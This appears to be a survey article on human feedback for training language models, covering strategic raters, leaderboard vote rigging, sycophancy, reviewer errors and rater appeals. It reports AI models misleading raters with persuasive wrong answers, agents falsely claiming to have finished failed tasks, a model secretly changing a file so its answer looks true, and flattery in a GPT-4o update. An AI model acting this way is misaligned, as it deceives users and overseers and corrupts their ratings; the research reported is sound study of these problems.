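*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to AI models instead of people, scoring a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict other models' answers. The researchers used these scores to train a model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to deceive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Training adjusts a model towards whatever earns the reward, whereas a person has to understand a pay rule and trust it. Qiu and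 colleagues say the biggest barrier to practical use is the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs, but they prove that a large and varied enough pool of participants can approximately make up for differences in those beliefs.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Peer prediction assumes that raters don't care what the developer does with their answers. Some do, particularly when rating political or moral questions, and a few cents per item won't outweigh that concern.

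Suppose three raters say how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, from 0 to 100, and the developer uses the mean. Their honest answers are 40, 50 and 60, so the mean is 50. If the rater who wants 60 reports 90 instead, the mean becomes 60, which is what they want. If the developer uses the median instead, the result stays at 50 whether that rater reports 60, 90 or 100. They could change it only by reporting less than 50, which would move the result further from 60. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting.

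The median achieves this because it doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from it. If two raters report 50 and the third sincerely reports 100, the median is still 50. That may be unfair if the third rater is the only one who needs detailed answers.

Asking raters to choose between two answers prevents them from exaggerating on any one item, but they can still lie strategically across several. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research showing that training a reward model on different people's preferences resembles a Borda count, a voting system in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two raters who like B falsely claim to prefer C to A, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7.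 Their false labels compare only A and C, so a developer who looked for raters promoting B might miss them.

### What strategyproof training costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse raters who each want the finished model to suit their own preferences. The developer wants the model that gives the raters the highest average satisfaction. The researchers show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences aren't strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. With one of these methods, a single rater can in the worst case reduce average satisfaction to almost nothing by pretending to care greatly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

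Preventing all such manipulation can also greatly reduce how satisfied raters are with the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one that rules out such manipulation) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is 10%, however many labels the developer collects. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. The first approach does badly if the other nine raters want the opposite, and the second does badly if nobody likes either option. When raters mostly agree, following one of them would satisfy most of the others too, so the 10% is not an estimate for a typical project.

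The researchers avoid this result by adding an assumption and allowing raters a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's labels.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights that each rater might give to each feature of an answer, such as its length or politeness.
3. Take the median weight across raters for each feature, using every combination of plausible weights.
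4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The added assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others, so each is like the number in the example with three raters. The most a rater can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons that rater makes. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves this limit. The comparisons must also cover the full range of behaviour the model could learn, not just good behaviour.

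The model's shortfall from the best possible average has a limit roughly proportional to:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

This leaves out factors for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the developer doubles the number of raters, it needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, and so eight times as many in total, to keep the second term unchanged.

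The assumptions are hard to satisfy with a chatbot. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, whereas developers use language models as reward models because nobody can list all the features that matter. Features also affect one another, since it is hard to add detail without adding length. The median is still a sensible choice when raters give a number for a single policy setting and might exaggerate. The median matters most when raters have authority, in Coyne's sense, because the developer then can't overrule a rater who tries to steer the model.

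### Manipulating public leaderboards

Anyone can vote on a public leaderboard, and companies benefit when their models rank highly. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily someone could manipulate the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The researchers used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes to avoid distorting the real rankings.

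Hiding the models' names from voters gives some protection, because a cheat first has to work out which model wrote each answer. The site also has more than 190 models, so any one of them appears in only about 1% of contests. Earlier research found that a cheat who voted only when the favoured model appeared might have to go through more than 10,000 contests to raise that model one place.

Min and colleagues found that a cheat could improve a model's ranking with far fewer votes, only hundreds, by also using votes between other models. This works because the site estimates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two models can slightly change the position of a third. In one simulation, the small model Phi-3-small rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by only one. This shows that the leaderboard was vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that anyone had manipulated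 it this way.

By then, the site had several defences. It looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name, and could adjust scores for length and style. A daily limit on votes from each internet address would make it hard to cast tens of thousands, but would be less effective against someone who needs only a few hundred. Min and colleagues told the operators about the problem in September 2024. They also tested several defences of their own and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

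## What happens when raters cannot check the answer?

A good pay rule can lead raters to report what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong. A rater who can't check an answer can only judge whether it looks right. Training makes the model produce more of whatever raters reward, so even honest ratings can teach it to give answers that look right whether or not they are.

Even a slight preference among raters for the wrong answer can have a large effect on the model. Suppose a tax question has two answers, a correct one that sounds hesitant and a wrong one that sounds confident. If raters choose the wrong one 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score 0.4 higher. With a β of 0.1, as in the first section, ideal training would multiply the model's odds of giving the wrong answer by about 58. A model that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time before training would then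 give it 86% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for any trait that some answers have and others lack, such as being wrong or agreeing with the user. In terms of odds, it says:

odds after training = odds before training × (average of exp(r/β) for answers with the trait / average of exp(r/β) for answers without it)

The averages cover the answers that the model would have given before training. If it almost never gave answers with the trait, training has few such answers to reinforce. Multiplying the odds by 58 raises a rate of 0.01% to only 0.6%.

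The rule also implies that a reward model can give correct answers a higher average score and still make the model less truthful. Suppose every correct answer scores 1, 90% of wrong answers score 0, and the other 10%, which are very persuasive, score 2. Training with β = 1 cuts the odds of a wrong answer by 40%, but training with β = 0.1 multiplies them by about 2,200, because the weaker penalty lets the model concentrate on the persuasive wrong answers.

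### Time, expertise and information

Raters may be unable to check an answer because they lack time, expertise or information about what the model did. An expert with three minutes to judge a claim about a long article has to skim. A rater with no medical training can spend all day on a dosage calculation and still miss an error. A rater who sees only an AI agent's closing message cannot tell whether the agent issued a refund, however much time or expertise they have.

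Raters' lack of information matters more now that models carry out long tasks with software. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claimed to have finished tasks they had failed. The rate of false claims varied widely between model families and was highest for Alibaba's Qwen models. Reading a model's reasoning may not help a rater spot a false claim. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success, its reasoning was more than twice as long as other models' and often contained words such as "successfully". The researchers suggest that it was justifying its claim instead of testing it.

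*OSReward* (2026) measured a similar problem in AI judges that saw only the last five screenshots of a computer task. When tasks ran past 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed attempts they marked as successful rose from 20% to 37%. A person looking at the same five screenshots would lack the same evidence.

A model can also hide evidence that its answer is wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a model that answers a user's question and secretly changes a file to make the answer appear true. The user rewards the answer without seeing the change, and training makes the model more likely to do this again.

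### Teaching a model to convince raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

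The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other from a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
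|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Improvement in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 41% → 48% | 43% → 59% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 47% → 70% | 41% → 65% | 30% → 48% |

With the task-specific reward model, people's judgments were less accurate than random guessing. They don't seem to have become less careful, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

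The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so people relied on their tests instead of following the logic. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage. The model answering the questions therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly,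 and the reward models couldn't identify correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then retrained the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened and withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing after training. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from access to the text.

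Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies also have to shorten their inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. But a rater with three minutes can look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do without the passage. The original paper also presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

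Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings, and the original readers had the passage in front of them. The experiment is still good evidence that a persuasive model can fool people who are short of time, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. The programming result may be more reliable. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain that model.

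### Ratings that reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are wrong. People seem to like it. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average than other answers. Hired raters may be less susceptible because they usually judge answers to someone else's question. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

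Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on several models and datasets and found that reward models often scored agreeing with a false belief higher than correcting it. Training then changed the models' behaviour in every set-up tested. The researchers propose subtracting just enough from the reward for agreement to stop sycophancy from increasing, which would leave in place any sycophancy the model had before training.

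In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse. It published no figures showing how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

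Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests on prepared datasets. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training, so both the training and the test will favour flattery if users reward it.

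Some expert testers did report that the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- block launches over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B tests look good
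- let some users opt in to an earlier trial phase
- publish the known limitations of each update.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later regret following the model's advice, but not when they never learn the advice was wrong.

### Giving raters an AI critic

A developer can also have a second model point out possible flaws and let the rater decide whether they are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated several critiques of that code. Because they already knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

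OpenAI compared code reviews by its CriticGPT model with reviews by contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time when the code contained mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, and more than 80% of the time when it contained inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs. The human reviewers made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

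CriticGPT's critiques also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. Contractors who started from its comments, and could delete, edit or add to them, wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but included fewer invented bugs, so the contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms.

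When serious bugs are rare, a critic's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 5% of programs have a serious bug, and the critic flags 80% of those programs and 20% of the sound ones. About five in six of its warnings will be false. A rater who believes the warnings will mark down good programs, while one who learns to ignore them gets no benefit from the critic.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged, and reviewers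 may have believed some false claims. The researchers didn't test whether helping raters this way leads to better models, because they say it would have been too expensive.

### When to ask a person and when to ask a model

AI raters now outperform people on some tasks, so the developer also has to decide which items a person should see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied one such task, fact-checking. AI assistance made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone. The researchers then used the AI's confidence to assign each item to a person or the AI, and got better results than either did alone.

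An invented example shows how this works. The AI is confident about 80% of the items.

| Who rates | Accuracy when the AI is confident | Accuracy when it is unsure | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| People | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| People with AI assistance | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| AI when confident, assisted people otherwise | 95% | 60% | 88% |

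In this example, assistance makes people 10 points more accurate overall but makes the combined system slightly worse, because people see only the items on which the AI's advice is poor. In the real study, assistance did improve on the AI's accuracy once the researchers divided the work this way. They advise developers to test any form of assistance together with the method for choosing items.

If people review only the items on which the AI has low confidence, they won't see its high-confidence errors. Developers can reduce this risk by also sending people a random sample of the high-confidence items.

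### When raters keep the suggestion

People tend to accept a suggested answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, or automation bias when people rely too much on a machine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 people on Prolific. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure given with each table was correct. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's but had chosen them themselves.

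The accuracy measure covers the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. People judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. Rejecting every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%, only about 10 points lower, and accepting every one would have scored 43%.

Raters caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. An AI critic or suggestion is therefore likely to mislead raters most when they lack the expertise to judge it.

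The researchers also randomly varied three parts of the task:

- **Extra work.** Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, whether wrong or right. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics.
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on later answers.
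- **Pay.** A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. The prize was small, and most people had little chance of winning it.

Participants' attitudes to AI were more closely related to their accuracy. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so some other difference between participants may explain the result.

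Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Some tables were hard, which could also have led to errors. To measure the effect, a developer could hide the suggestions from a random group of raters. People don't accept every suggestion. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected well over a hundred of a model's suggestions, often where a word such as "measures" had led the model to the wrong label.

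Beck and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that errors are more systematic when people correct a machine's labels than when they label from scratch. Raters who see the same wrong suggestion may all accept it, and their high agreement will then make the labels look better than they are. Having to correct a suggestion may also discourage raters from rejecting it, so the researchers suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

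### Do experts, time, sources or opposing arguments help?

More time clearly helps when a strict limit stops raters from reading the material. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers for the reading task that Wen and colleagues used. But the human reviewers compared with CriticGPT missed many bugs despite spending 50 minutes on each review. In the emissions experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), although slower participants did better once the researchers accounted for their other characteristics.

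Access to the source has the largest measured effect, but it was measured in models rather than people. When Chandna and colleagues retrained the reading model, source access was the main difference between accuracy close to guessing and 72% accuracy. Human raters also need enough time to use a source, and three minutes was too short for people given a long passage.

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of garbled numbers but only 31% of errors about reporting rules. This suggests that experts would help, but the study didn't test any, and Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less capable evaluators. A developer could measure how much experts help by having them and ordinary raters judge the same answers, including some with plausible planted errors.

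A rater can also hear opposing arguments, with one model defending an answer and another attacking it. McAleese and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such debates helped people judge answers about stories they hadn't read. On the fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity*, however, debate made raters more likely to reject the AI's advice both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy was no better than the baseline. A developer who counted only the wrong suggestions that raters accepted would have mistaken this result for an improvement.

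## Who checks the raters, and can raters contest the result?

Reviewers check many ratings before they enter the dataset, but reviewers make mistakes too. HumanSignal's *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide to the company's labelling software, warns that a reviewer's mistake can do more damage than a rater's. If a project has only one layer of review, the item goes into use as soon as the reviewer finishes with it. Some projects add another layer, in which someone audits the reviewed work or settles disagreements between the rater and the reviewer.

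### How reviewers add errors

A reviewer usually sees the rater's answer before forming a view. HumanSignal tells reviewers to judge every task as if they were labelling it from scratch, and to check each factual claim even if the rater is an expert. This is hard because seeing an answer first can pull the reviewer's judgement towards it. Munir and colleagues warn about the same effect, called anchoring, in projects where people only verify labels that a model has produced.

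Reviewers can also approve work without reading it. If raters are right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 95% of the time too. HumanSignal's software shows how long reviewers spend and what share of tasks they accept, fix or reject, but a careful reviewer of good work can have the same acceptance rate as one who doesn't read it. The developer can tell them apart by adding work with known errors to the reviewers' queue, as it can with raters who check a model's suggestions.

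Some reviewers read carefully but enforce their own taste. HumanSignal asks them not to penalise a rater for reaching a correct conclusion in a different way. Such corrections can hurt a rater's record, as the scoring rules in Appen's *Guide to: Advanced Options and Quality Assurance Classes* illustrate. On the software of Appen, a large data-labelling company, reviewers mark how serious an item's faults are, from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (very poor). The software rejects the item if its marks add up to a threshold that the client has set. It also calculates two scores:

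quality score = 1 − (total severity / number of items reviewed)

acceptance score = items accepted without any change / number of items submitted

In Appen's example, four items have severities of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, so the quality score is 52.5%. The reviewer accepted only one item unchanged, so the acceptance score is 25%. If a reviewer considers an item perfect but rewrites a sentence to suit their own style, the rater's acceptance score falls while the quality score stays the same.

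A developer can find unusually strict reviewers by assigning items at random and comparing rejection rates. If one reviewer rejects 25% of 200 items and another rejects 5% of a different 200, the gap is almost six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the rates don't show which reviewer is right, so someone else would have to judge a sample of both reviewers' decisions.

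### Reviewing visible work or rating it blind

The developer can hide a rater's label from the reviewer so that it doesn't influence the review. The reviewer then labels the item independently, as a second rater. A third person settles any disagreement, a step called adjudication.

The table compares the options for an invented set of yes-or-no questions. The original rater is right 80% of the time, each of the other people is right 90% of the time when they read the item, and everyone makes mistakes independently.

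| Method | Original labels that the next person agrees with | Final labels that are wrong | Extra judgements per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 20% | 0 |
| Reviewer approves half the labels unread | 87% | 15% | 50 |
| Reviewer reads everything and isn't swayed | 74% | 10% | 100 |
| Blind second rating, then adjudication | 74% | about 5% | 126 |

The lazy reviewer leaves more errors in the data but makes the raters look better, with an approval rate of 87% compared with the careful reviewer's 74%. For every 100 items, the careful reviewer fixes 18 wrong labels but also changes 8 right ones to wrong ones, so almost a third of their corrections are mistakes that the rater could have pointed out. With adjudication, fewer than one right label in 100 ends up wrong.

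In this example, all of the improvement over the careful reviewer comes from adjudication. Hiding the label helps only if seeing it would have swayed the reviewer. As with AI suggestions, a developer could measure this effect by hiding the rater's label on a random tenth of items. If reviewers approve 87% of the labels they can see but independently match only 74% of the labels they can't see, the 13-point gap comes from anchoring or from approving labels without reading the items.

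Blind rating is practical when raters choose between two answers, but much less so when a rater has spent hours writing a rubric, because a second rater would have to write another one.

### Contractors removed for using AI

Reviewers also look for raters who have handed their work to a chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the technology site 404 Media on 22 September, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for this reason. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors from these projects, two of whom worked through Mercor. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

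One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that nothing else gets workers removed as quickly. A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

An internal document told reviewers how to handle suspected cases:

- They must not use GPTZero or any other AI detection tool, because such tools are unreliable.
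- They must not use AI themselves to review work or write comments, and this includes Grammarly and AI translation.
- They should judge the overall pattern and not rely on one clue.
- They must not tell raters why they suspect AI, because raters could then hide it more easily.

The clues include repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether the work is AI-generated. One told Cox that colleagues usually say yes, but Cox doesn't report how often reviewers' suspicions turn out to be right.

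Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid people from using language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. It didn't explain in its statement how it confirms this or whether the person can respond.

The contractor who described the removals said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but gave no rate, so it is hard to judge how many accusations are fair. Suppose reviewers flag 80% of raters who use AI and 5% of those who don't. If 20% of raters use AI, one in five of the people flagged will be innocent, but that rises to three in four if only 2% use it.

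Several clues together are weaker evidence than they might seem, because they can have the same innocent cause. For example, an experienced writer may work quickly and also like dashes.

### Should raters know why they are under suspicion?

There is a good reason for secrecy, since a rater who learns that speed gave them away can leave the page open longer next time. But a wrongly accused rater can't answer a charge without knowing what it is. A lawyer suspected of rating too fast could explain that they have handled the same kind of case for years, but they won't know to say so if the letter mentions only "authenticity".

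The developer could avoid part of this conflict by testing the rater without revealing the clues. For example, it could watch the rater do a similar task live, or ask for notes and earlier drafts. Asking the rater to explain an old preference label would be a poor test, given Wu's choice-blindness results.

Another option is to have someone outside the project review the evidence and decide the case without telling the rater the details. The rater still couldn't rebut each clue, but at least the decision would no longer rest with the accuser. Cox's article doesn't mention any such procedure.

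### Raters who choose the worst answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person said they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the model. They weren't sure how much difference it made, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

One saboteur among hundreds of raters probably makes little difference if everyone rates similar items. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A. If 5% of labels come from people who choose at random, A's share falls to 78.5%, and the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 1.30. If those people instead always pick the answer they think is worse, A's share falls twice as far, to 77%, and the gap falls to 1.21. Sabotage would matter more on a specialist topic where one person supplies most of the labels.

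A rater who always picks the worst answer will fail gold items more often than someone who guesses, unless they recognise those items and answer them honestly.

### How a rater can appeal

A rejection often costs the rater money. CrowdGen, a platform for freelance data work, pays only for accepted submissions on most of its projects (*How do I avoid work rejection and non-payment?*). Clients can abuse such rules. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes mass rejections on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which clients reject legitimate work to get free labour. Raters may also fail for lack of training. In a survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

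The companies' public instructions offer raters these ways to respond:

| Company | What the rater can do | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appen | Comment on a reviewer's feedback, or dispute the result, if the client has enabled these options | Not stated for disputes; project managers can read comments | Not stated |
| CrowdGen | Open a ticket headed "Work Rejection Dispute" | The project team | Typically 3–5 business days, longer when there are many disputes |
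| HumanSignal | Send support a detailed description of the problem | "Our team" | Not stated |

None of these instructions guarantees an independent decision. HumanSignal covers disputed decisions and removals in two sentences. CrowdGen sends disputes to the team that runs the project, and that team may have written the rules that led to the rejection.

Appen's comment option is weaker than an appeal, because a comment doesn't change the item's status. The rater may not know why an item was rejected, because reviewers can send it back without leaving a comment and clients can hide the category of fault that the reviewer selected. If the item still falls short after the rater has reworked it twice, the software stops sending it back.

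Appealing may not be worth a rater's time even when they are right. Suppose a rater who normally earns $20 an hour loses $5 on a rejected task, and writing an appeal takes an unpaid half hour. They could have earned $10 in that time, and the appeal would recover only $5. They may still appeal to protect their record, but the developer shouldn't assume that an uncontested rejection was correct.

### Fairwork's standard and workers' experience

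Fairwork (2025), a research project run from Oxford and Berlin, holds employers to a higher standard. It says workers should be able to appeal dismissals and other disciplinary measures without being worse off for it. They should also be able to appeal decisions made by AI systems, through a process that gives workers a collective voice. If such an appeal succeeds, the employer should reverse the decision and change how it makes similar ones.

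Fairwork assessed Appen's site in Imus, the Philippines, which employed about 1,400 data workers. Appen scored 4 out of 10 overall but received both points for fair management, the category that includes appeals. At first, it was unclear how workers could raise concerns about their managers. Appen later showed Fairwork that workers have five working days to appeal against a dismissal, and that they can contest quality audits and other evaluations that affect their performance scores. It also added the process for contesting evaluations to its code of conduct and material for new employees.

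Fairwork doesn't report who decides these appeals, how long they take or how many workers have won, so the points are better evidence that Appen has a written policy than that the policy works.

Several of the 14 people Fairwork interviewed described their managers as supportive, and workers generally thought the policies against harassment and abuse of authority were effective. But a long-serving annotator whom Fairwork calls Carlos said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining, and that workers on some projects were afraid to speak up. Contracts also ended with the project, so many workers worried about losing work suddenly, and even one who won an appeal could be out of work when the client left.

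Fairwork also surveyed 129 workers but didn't aim for a representative sample. The assessment covered employees at one site, whereas most of the million or more people Appen claims in its workforce are remote freelancers.

A company's policies may also fail to reach workers it hires through partners. In *Who Powers AI?*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) assessed Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that provides data work to refugees, partly through subcontractors. When fieldwork began in 2024, the researchers found too little evidence that the company reliably monitored its subcontractors' working conditions. The company made 14 changes during the assessment and scored 6 out of 10.

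### Letting raters argue with each other

Raters can also settle a disagreement among themselves. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a task with official answers, in which people decided whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a particular place. The rules weren't obvious. One let raters assume that a national official had lived in the country they served. In one sentence, the only sign that "Bush" was a national official was a mention of "his secretary of state".

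Each person answered, wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answer. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for people who only answered. People who had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time before they saw an opposing argument, which accounts for more than half of the difference. Asking only for reasons may therefore give some of the benefit with less work, although the researchers couldn't rule out that a different kind of worker stayed for the longer task.

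A further experiment compared complete systems at equal cost on 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard. A majority vote was right 58% of the time, a method like Dawid and Skene's 64% and MicroTalk 84%. Extra votes didn't help, because most people got the hardest sentences wrong. The 84% result depended on keeping only workers who wrote relatively complex justifications. MicroTalk took workers a median of 25 minutes, compared with 15 for answering alone.

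Arguments can spread errors as well as correct them. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many people gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. In a later test, people changed 46% of their answers when the researchers wrote the arguments and 20% when other workers wrote them, but the share of changes that led to the right answer was about the same.

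Whether argument helps depends on how often people were right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)g − ab

Here a is the initial accuracy, g is the share of wrong answers that people correct, and b is the share of right answers that they abandon. Suppose g is 30% and b is 10%. Argument then raises accuracy by 6 percentage points if people start out 60% accurate, but lowers it by 2 points if they start out 80% accurate. Developers should therefore save argument for the items that divide raters.

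In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) replaced the single opposing argument with a live chat between two people who disagreed. On a similar set of questions, chatting raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading one argument. But each discussion took 225 seconds of worker time on average and paid 50 cents, while reading and responding to an argument took 14 seconds and paid 5 cents. Each group had only 9 to 16 people.

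In a word-association game, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. Only 12 people took part, and there was no comparison group. Each question also had one best answer, which experts had agreed on in advance, and that makes it easier for someone with a good argument to persuade the others.

Discussion didn't clearly make people better at the task. When they later answered four new questions alone, those who had chatted were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had never argued, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues recommend discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. For ordinary training data, they think it may be cheaper to collect more labels and accept some errors.

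### When raters shouldn't have to agree

Discussion can't settle some disagreements because they have no right answer. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), groups of three discussed questions like those in MicroTalk and whether a text was sarcastic. Each group had one dissenter. After two rounds of discussion, each member decided separately and could call the case "irresolvable".

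The researchers found that discussion could improve accuracy. Whether a group resolved its disagreement depended partly on why its members disagreed, how divided they were, and how much and how well they discussed the case.

Several features of the experiment made it easier to keep disagreeing with the group. People used pseudonyms and didn't see each other's final answers until everyone had decided. The researchers also gave extra classification tasks to anyone with few disputes to discuss, so nobody could save work by guessing the popular answer at the start. A commercial platform that makes raters discuss disputes unpaid gives them a reason to guess the popular answer.

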